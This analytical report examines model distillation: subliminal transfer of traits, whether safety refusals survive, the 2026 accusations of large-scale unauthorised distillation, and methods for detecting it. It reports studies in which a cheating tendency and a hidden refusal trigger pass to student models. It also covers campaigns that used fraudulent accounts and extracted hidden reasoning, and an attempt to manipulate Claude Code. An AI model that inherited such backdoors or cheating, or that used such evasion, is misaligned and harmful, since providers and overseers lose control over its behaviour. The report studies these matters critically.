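Cloud and colleagues found that a preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In their explanation, training a model to prefer owls changes some of its weights, and those changes slightly affect which numbers it writes. A student model with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers most easily by making similar changes, which also make it prefer owls. A different model has its units in a different order, so the changes that help it imitate the numbers need not make it prefer owls.

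Later experiments mostly support this, with some exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. After training on numbers from an OLMo model biased toward cats, Qwen chose the cat 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0%. Tang and colleagues ran many more trials on small models. They trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model and counted how many of the other students showed a stronger preference than every control.

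| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect extends beyond favourite animals to skills and behaviours. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. After training on those answers, a student with the same base model scored 59.8% on letter counting, up from 27.3%. In another experiment, the teacher tended to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on number sequences from that teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

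Students were also tested on a harder skill, predicting the output of a small random neural network. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, while those of a student trained on sampled text explained none. Hidden conditional behaviours may follow the same pattern. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students inherited little of a teacher's secret refusal trigger from the teacher's text but substantially more from its probabilities.

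A competitor that queries a closed model usually can't see the model's output probabilities and usually trains a student built on a different base model, so this kind of transfer should be weak. It becomes more likely if both companies built on the same open-weight model.

### Whether safeguards transfer

Anthropic wrote that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the original, but it published no measurements to support this. The claim is certainly true of the separate programs that providers run to screen queries and answers, because a student model cannot copy those by imitating text. Whether the student learns to refuse dangerous requests has to be tested by experiment.

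The largest reported decline in safety comes from a medical model. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron-7B. After training, the student gave unsafe replies to 86% of prompts that asked for dangerous help, up from 46%. Meditron was itself poorly protected, but its rate was lower, at 66%. The test set had only 50 handwritten prompts. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports declines in safety across several model families. Training on harmless examples made the students more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

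Adding the teacher's refusals to the data does not reliably solve the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three student models on o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The share of harmful prompts answered unsafely rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. For Llama 3 8B, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. About a third of o1-mini's replies were careful discussions of a sensitive subject, not flat refusals. Removing these reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it, which suggests that the students had learned to discuss such subjects but not where to stop.

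Reasoning traces can have a similar flaw. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that student models trained on R1's safe answers kept producing harmful ones, because the reasoning behind the safe answers was often careless about risk. Discarding every example with such reasoning would have left only 6.6% of the data.

Training on another model's outputs does not always remove safeguards. In the 2023 experiments, students produced less toxic text the more ChatGPT data they trained on, and they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a 25.3% gain in safety when a model distilled from R1 trained on safety examples from Qwen3-8B, though its reasoning got worse. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models were only slightly more toxic than ordinary ones on harmless prompts (20.3% against 17.7%). They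 leaked private information less often but expressed stereotypes about twice as often.

A student model can also pick up a teacher's caution, or lack of it, from ordinary answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept a risk of harming people in pursuit of a goal. Both versions answered the same science and maths questions, and Tang and Yen trained students from other model families on only the correct answers. In workplace scenarios, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harmful option 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model. With either set of teachers, the students' refusals of openly harmful requests did not change consistently, so a student can inherit one part of a teacher's safety behaviour without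 another.

Distillation often weakens safeguards, by amounts that vary with the data and the student model. The loss depends little on whether the teacher's owner gave permission, since fine-tuning on harmless examples written by people can also weaken refusals. Safety training can partly reverse the loss. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that models distilled from R1 were 2.17% less accurate than their base models at identifying risky content. Further safety training raised their accuracy from 74.0% to 83.1%, higher than before distillation. Anthropic's warning is plausible for a developer that adds no safety training, but it isn't evidence of how safe any particular competitor's model is.

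### Unintended transfer through public text

Gudibande and colleagues built their main dataset entirely from ChatGPT output that other people had made public. It contained about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT (a website where users posted their chats), 27,000 answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. The researchers did not need to use OpenAI's API to collect this data, so OpenAI's records would show the original users and not them.

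A developer may also collect a competitor's outputs unknowingly when it gathers web pages for pretraining, because people paste model output into articles, forum posts and computer code without labelling it. If one chatbot had written 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token collection, its share would be 15 billion tokens, 100 times as much as the largest dataset in the 2023 experiments. Each token would probably have less effect than in those experiments, since the text would be scattered among human-written pages and later training would partly overwrite what the model learned from it.

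Public training datasets are a more concentrated source of competitors' outputs. OpenThoughts-114k contains R1's reasoning on problems in mathematics, science and programming, and the s1 team publicly released its 1,000 Gemini traces. A developer that trains on one of these datasets is indirectly using DeepSeek's or Google's outputs. If it then publishes its own model's answers, another developer can train on those, and the new dataset's description may no longer mention the original teacher model.

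Data that a developer pays people to write can also contain model output. Gudibande and colleagues noted in 2023 that it had become common to use language models to help crowd workers, expand datasets and find mislabelled examples. If a contractor secretly uses a rival's chatbot to write the answers, the developer receives the rival's output labelled as human work, and its own purchase records will wrongly list the data as human-written.

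## What has been reported about unauthorised distillation

OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic has a similar rule and does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Chinese developers have been accused of breaking such rules since at least January 2025. Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that month that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The accusers began to publish figures in 2026.

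### The accusations of February 2026

On 12 February OpenAI sent a letter to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI wrote that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces to generating synthetic training data, cleaning it on a large scale, and training their models to prefer better answers. It said they reached its models through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers, which hid who was making the requests. OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models, according to Just Security.

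On the same day, Google published a report describing a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English. Google called such activity a form of intellectual property theft. Computer Weekly's account does not link the campaign to a named company.

Anthropic gave far more detail on 23 February. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. (An exchange is roughly one query and its answer.)

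DeepSeek had the smallest campaign, with over 150,000 exchanges. In some prompts, it gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers, for use in reinforcement learning. It also asked for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought these were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

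Moonshot's campaign involved over 3.4 million exchanges covering tool use, coding, data analysis, image interpretation and the development of agents that operate a computer. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

MiniMax's campaign involved over 13 million exchanges about coding and tool use. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

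### The accusations of April to September 2026

In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that coordinated campaigns were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. In July, he accused Moonshot of taking proprietary functions from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

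Anthropic had meanwhile accused a fourth company, Alibaba. On 10 June it wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren about Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported that people linked to Qwen had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. CyberScoop put the number of exchanges at 28.8 million, nearly twice the February total for three companies.

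The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on 8 September 2026 in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They judged from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' model development, not a supplement to it.

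The agencies also named the American models each company had used. They said, for example, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5 and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They also said MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

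Some of these details cannot be right as written. The agencies said DeepSeek distilled 12 listed models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 existed. Claude 3.7, for example, came out in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. The agencies may have meant the 2025 updates to V3 and R1. Even so, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the period the agencies gave.

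The list of 18 models for Moonshot also has oddities. It includes "Nano Banana" and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image separately, though the first is the popular name for the second. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which nobody needs a fraudulent account to use because OpenAI released its weights under a permissive licence. These slips do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, since the public cannot see the intelligence behind it.

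Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published a second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In it, the company attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). WDEZ reported that the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Because the period overlaps with the one in the June letter, the two figures cannot be added.

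The Hacker News counted seven campaigns in this report, while Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) counted five, totalling nearly 200 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for most of the traffic on either count.

Anthropic also described two newer ways of collecting answers. It said DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude and kept its responses as training data. Some of these conversations contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and state-affiliated bodies. Resellers, according to Anthropic, also secretly saved their customers' conversations with American models and sold the transcripts to AI developers.

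On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot as well. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, which OpenAI first observed in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI, the operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to reveal this reasoning, without breaking its encryption or reaching stored conversations. OpenAI said that individuals associated with Moonshot were behind part of the campaign, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

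### How Anthropic linked accounts to companies

The accounts in these campaigns were not in the names of the companies behind them. Proxy services, known in China as "transfer stations", open accounts in bulk under invented identities, often with stolen cards, and resell access. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it.

The almost 25,000 accounts in the June letter averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which is unremarkable for someone using Claude at work. Investigators therefore start by looking for related accounts, because the pattern appears only across them. In DeepSeek's case, groups of accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of queries at coordinated times. Anthropic also found variations of a single prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show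 its complete reasoning.

The next step is to find out who controls the group. Anthropic used IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, and "request metadata", the technical information that accompanies a query. For instance, a programming tool might send the path of its working folder, which might contain an employee's user name. Anthropic did not say which kinds of metadata it used, but it said it had traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

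These clues differ in strength. Shared payment cards and synchronised timing are good evidence that one operator runs many accounts, but that operator could be a reseller with many customers. A match with named employees points to a company much more directly, unless someone planted it. A match with a product plan is weak evidence on its own, because AI companies release models so often that busy periods will coincide with some company's launch.

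Counting one company's exchanges is harder than showing that the company was involved. Anthropic found a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with other customers' requests. To attribute 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, Anthropic had to separate MiniMax's queries from everyone else's, and it has not published how it did so or how large the error might be. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, collects the February and June figures and describes them as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. It adds that the use of a relay does not prove that every customer is distilling.

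Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary work. The three agencies wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code to develop its own software. If 200 engineers each ran coding agents that made 500 requests a day, they would make 13 million requests in 130 days without using any of the answers for training. Ordinary work is a weaker explanation for repeated variations of one prompt, which look like the mass production of training examples, although large-scale testing could produce something similar.

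Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's February findings gave totals, conclusions and one approximate prompt, although the company wrote that it was publishing them "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The account records, the metadata and nearly all the queries remain private. Anthropic did share technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, who can compare them with their own records.

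Several accusers have now given similar accounts, which makes it unlikely that the campaigns were invented or reported by simple mistake. But the accusers are not fully independent, because they share information. The companies among them also compete with the accused, and Anthropic used the February report to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported.

The evidence of unauthorised access is fairly strong. Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China, so a Chinese company that used it through fake identities broke the rules whatever it did with the answers.

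### How much text the campaigns yielded

The accusers mostly count exchanges, but training data is usually measured in tokens. The table converts exchanges to tokens at an assumed average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, including the query and the answer.

| Company and date of accusation | Exchanges reported | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 0.3 billion |
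| Moonshot, February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 6.8 billion |
| MiniMax, February 2026 | Over 13 million | 26 billion |
| Alibaba, June 2026 | 28.8 million | 58 billion |
| Alibaba, September 2026 (overlaps with June) | 151 million | 302 billion |

Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 16 million exchanges in the February report come to about 32 billion tokens. The true average could be well above or below that. A grade may be a single number, while a coding agent can send tens of thousands of tokens with each request, many of them repeated from the previous request. The total would be 8 billion tokens at 500 per exchange and 160 billion at 10,000.

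The comparison between companies is less sensitive to the assumption. MiniMax had 87 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's would have to be 87 times as long as MiniMax's on average to make up the difference. MiniMax's place above Moonshot is less certain, because the order would reverse if Moonshot's exchanges were about four times as long as MiniMax's.

All these amounts are small compared with pretraining data. DeepSeek's 0.3 billion tokens equal about 0.001% of the 33 trillion it used to pretrain its larger V4 model, and even Alibaba's 302 billion would be only 0.9% of that amount. Post-training is a better comparison because it uses much less data and can still change a model a great deal. The s1 team improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 examples, and DeepSeek used 800,000 for its own distilled models. If DeepSeek collected 150,000 answers from Claude, they would be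 enough to teach a narrow skill or train a model to grade answers, but would be a modest part of a large company's post-training data. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have supplied a whole post-training programme, even if most were unusable.

Answers on this scale are also cheap. Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models had a list price of $15 per million tokens written in 2025. If Claude had written all 32 billion tokens at that price, they would have cost $480,000, less than a fifth of the estimated cost of training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model.

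Training on the answers also takes few chips. One pass over 6.8 billion tokens would need about 0.04% of the computation Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. Anthropic argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and that chip restrictions therefore limit it. This argument is more convincing for reinforcement learning with Claude as the grader than for simple imitation, because reinforcement learning requires the student model to write many answers of its own.

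### Evidence that developers trained on the answers

Anthropic's logs show DeepSeek's requests but not its training data, so Anthropic has only indirect evidence that Claude's outputs were used for training. The strongest evidence is that MiniMax's queries suited the model it was preparing, and that MiniMax switched to a new version of Claude within a day of its release. Even this isn't proof, because someone who only wanted help with programming might also switch to a better model immediately.

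The best direct evidence comes from Chinese researchers' own publications. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which AsiaOne ran as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies had developed software to automate it, and specialist workers prepared the material for training smaller models.

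In one of three projects the review describes in some detail, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In their November 2024 paper, they warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

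In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026 a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems. The team used the plans to help train a smaller model to do this coordination.

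The people who did this training reported it themselves, so it does not have to be inferred from account data. The Alibaba paper shows that researchers at one of the accused companies trained Qwen models on OpenAI's outputs. It does not show that Alibaba trained models on Claude's answers in 2026, or that it trained its leading models on a competitor's outputs. The projects were also open and fairly small. Assuming 2,000 tokens per example, the university's dataset would hold about 21 million tokens, a fourteenth of the estimate for DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude.

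A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because an American model answers a difficult question once, and the Chinese team can then train on the answer as often as it likes. Saved answers also limit what account records can show, because a developer that buys transcripts from a reseller might not appear in the provider's logs. Tests of the finished models, including a study of Kimi K3's similarity to other models, offer a different kind of evidence.

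### The replies from China

The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment on the accusation about Fable 5, and Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not answer Reuters. A company may have legal reasons not to comment, so silence is not an admission.

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer before most of these accusations. It told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained the base model on web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models. This reply does not address what Anthropic later reported about Claude.

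The Chinese government has replied at greater length. Its embassy called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 9 September a commerce ministry spokesperson responded to the three agencies, calling the allegations groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world, including American companies, use to learn from one another, and said that calling it an attack showed "a clear double standard". The spokesperson added that China would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

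Chen and Li added that the agencies had provided no evidence. This is largely true of the public text, which lists models and capabilities but does not show how the agencies know about them. The argument that distillation is normal practice is weaker, because the agencies and Anthropic both acknowledge that the technique is legitimate. They object to the false identities, the evasion of regional limits and the breach of the providers' terms, and the ministry's reported remarks did not address these objections.

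Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting in cases of real theft. It made no concrete commitments.

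A second version of the double-standard charge, which many Western commentators share, is that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to authors who accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books. OpenAI faces a group of copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their conduct differed from that of the Chinese companies and received no answer. The comparison weakens the accusers' moral position, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

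### Whether American companies distil Chinese models

On 27 July, China's commerce ministry said that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In the reported statement, the ministry named no companies and gave no figures.

American examples are nevertheless easy to find. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron models on answers from DeepSeek's R1, according to its 2025 report on the models. Anyone who trains on the public dataset OpenThoughts-114k is also distilling R1. So the ministry's claim is true of at least some American companies, although nobody has shown how many.

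Unlike the accusations against Chinese companies, these examples do not involve evading a provider's restrictions. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that expressly allows people to train other models on its outputs, so Nvidia needed no false accounts and broke no terms. To support a charge of equivalent conduct, the ministry would need a case in which an American company evaded a Chinese provider's restrictions, and there appears to be no public evidence of one. The difference arises partly because American companies have less reason to evade restrictions when the best Chinese models are free to download.

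### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The US official who described the Chengdu meeting told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement of distillation's effect.

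The two positions differ less than they seem to. If distillation accounted for 30% of the narrowing and four other causes for 17.5% each, distillation would be the largest single cause but still explain less than a third. The policy argument depends on the size of distillation's share, which neither side has quantified.

Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three agencies called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because, they said, it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. They did not estimate that cost.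 DeepSeek's report had said that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

Outside researchers have measured the gap between American and Chinese models more often than its causes. Using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and by about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. The lead grew to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a difference of 5.

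This history is not entirely consistent with distillation being the main cause. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", and campaigns that began then could have affected only the last few months of the fall from 26 points to 3. The gap then widened during much of 2025, when, according to the agencies, DeepSeek and Moonshot were distilling on a large scale. However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have grown even more in 2025 without distillation. SCSP recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains and cautions that benchmarks cannot separate them from the effects of distillation.

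R1 is the case that outsiders have examined most closely. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs. But other teams had reproduced much of the method, and Tunstall thought their results showed that reinforcement learning alone could produce very strong reasoning. If so, R1 would probably have been nearly as good without OpenAI's outputs. This may not be true of the coding agents of 2026, which must learn long sequences of actions that are expensive to generate and hard to check.

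The gain also depends on what else a developer could have learned from, as the experiments with GPT-5.4 mini and R1 showed. Chinese companies can train on each other's open-weight models, so losing access to Claude would set them back most just after Anthropic releases a much stronger model. That would explain why MiniMax switched so quickly.

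## Testing whether a model was trained on another model's outputs

Account records can show who collected a model's answers, but an outsider usually has to examine a developer's finished model to find out whether it was trained on them.

Training on another model's outputs is harder to detect than a modified copy. A distilled student does not contain its teacher's weights, so the permutation test has no copied weights to detect.

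A model trained on another model's outputs picks up some of its behaviour, such as turns of phrase, ways of setting out an argument and characteristic mistakes. But two models may also share these habits because they were trained on the same websites, so an investigator needs to know how similar they would have been without distillation. This is hard to establish because almost every recent model was trained on some ChatGPT output, which leaves few models free of it for comparison.

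### Models that name a rival

Users sometimes notice that one company's model identifies itself as another's. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when prompts are selected to provoke it. They started with 50 prompts about a model's identity and used a program to rewrite them repeatedly, keeping those that drew a contradictory answer. They used GPT-4o mini to judge the replies. The "strict score" is the share of attempts in which the model identified itself as another developer's product.

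DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max both scored 0.25. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude, while the smaller Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao hardly ever gave a wrong identity. Lee and colleagues interpreted the scores as degrees of distillation, but their comparison of base models with finished versions casts doubt on this.

| Model | Strict score, base model | Strict score, after post-training |
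|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Each finished model began as the base model beside it, so it had been trained on at least as much of other models' output. The scores fell because post-training teaches a model its own name. A developer can therefore remove this sign easily, and a score of zero is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on another model's outputs.

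A high score is weak evidence too. The web contains many conversations where an assistant says it is ChatGPT, so a base model that hasn't been given a name will tend to say the same. The highest score in the table is for a base model from Meta, not one from China.

### Similar answers and writing style

Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5. Another version of GPT-4o averaged 4.24. Qwen-Max scored 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. As a check, the team fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, and the model's score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three.

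This check confirms that the score rises when a model imitates GPT-4o. It does not show what a model that had never seen GPT-4o's answers would score, because the comparison included no model known not to have seen them. Two good answers to a mathematics problem will also resemble each other simply because both are right.

A classifier can detect habits in a model's answers that a rating from 1 to 5 would miss. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

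Much of the signal is in word choice. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". When the researchers shuffled the words of every answer, a classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy. Having another model paraphrase the answers reduced accuracy only to 91.4%, and translating them into Chinese only to 91.8%, so the models also differ in what they say. Summarising each answer in one paragraph reduced accuracy to 58.1%. In each case the researchers trained a new classifier on the altered text. An investigator could do the same only by knowing or guessing how a developer had rewritten its training data.

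Models trained on another model's outputs inherit these habits. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two models' answers apart with 98.9% accuracy.

An investigator might therefore train a classifier on the outputs of several possible teachers and ask which of them a suspect model most resembles. Sun and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-4 to their group of models, then did this with each model left out in turn. With Grok left out, the classifier labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. That might mean that xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's outputs, that both learned from similar data, or that ChatGPT's style is close to the average of all assistants. The classifier had to choose one of the five remaining models for every answer, even if none of them was related to Grok.

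The method also can't show which of two similar models influenced the other. With ChatGPT left out, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. But the study used a version of GPT-4o as "ChatGPT", and OpenAI released the GPT-4o family months before Phi-4 came out. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on a great deal of synthetic data, so Phi-4 more plausibly came to resemble GPT-4o than the reverse.

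### Comparing a model with its earlier version

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem of general similarity by looking at how a model has changed. The method needs an earlier model from the same family, called the reference. If a developer trained the newer model on a teacher's answers, it should predict those answers better than the reference does.

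The investigator collects each candidate teacher's answers to a set of public questions, then measures the average loss per token under both models. (A lower loss means more predictable text.) A candidate's score is

f = loss under the reference − loss under the suspect

Suppose answers from teacher A have a loss of 1.10 under the reference and 0.80 under the suspect, while those from teacher B have losses of 0.55 and 0.50. A has the higher score, 0.30 against 0.05, because the suspect has learned to predict A's answers. B's answers have a lower loss under both models, perhaps because they are simply written.

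To test the method, Rawat and colleagues distilled four small models from three teachers: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They kept the 19 students that had improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Using only the student's loss, without a reference, identified the right teacher for 28.6% of the students taught by Llama and for none of the others. In one experiment, training a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen student on 32 examples was enough for the method to identify each of the three teachers.

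The method also ranked DeepSeek's R1 first among ten candidates for each of seven public models whose makers had said they used it. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. This is a serious limitation because the companies that complain most about distillation hide their models' reasoning.

Choosing the right teacher from a list is easier than deciding whether the list contains it. For the second task, Rawat and colleagues measured how far the top candidate's score exceeded the runner-up's. They reported distillation only if this margin was significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of questions and the same teacher ranked first on both. To measure false positives, they removed the real teacher from the list and counted how often the method still reported distillation. They set each threshold without using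 the student they were about to test or, in a harder version, without using the teacher they were about to test.

| Models tested | Left out when setting the threshold | Real teacher detected | Wrong teacher reported after removing the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 students made for the study | The student | 13 | 0 |
| 19 students made for the study | The teacher | 13 | 5 |
| 7 public models distilled from R1 | The student | 6 | 0 |

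Among the researchers' own students, the method detected every one taught by the two reasoning models but only one of the seven taught by Llama, which writes no long reasoning trace. The strength of the signal depends mainly on the teacher, so a threshold that suits one teacher may be wrong for another. For an investigator testing a new teacher, the relevant result is the table's second row, which has five false reports in 19.

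Even these figures may overstate the method's accuracy. Every model in the table had learned from a teacher, so the experiment did not measure how often the method would wrongly flag a model that had none. The tests also covered only students that had imitated a single teacher in the last stage of training, whereas commercial developers often use several teachers at several stages. Nobody knows which model the method would identify if one wrote the training data and another rewrote it.

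The method can also fail when a teacher model is given unusual instructions. When the researchers had Llama answer in a special format and trained four student models on its answers, the method identified the right teacher for two of them. Adding examples of each student's own writing to the teachers' prompts raised this to three.

Rawat and colleagues then tested three models whose teachers are unknown, and called the results preliminary. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

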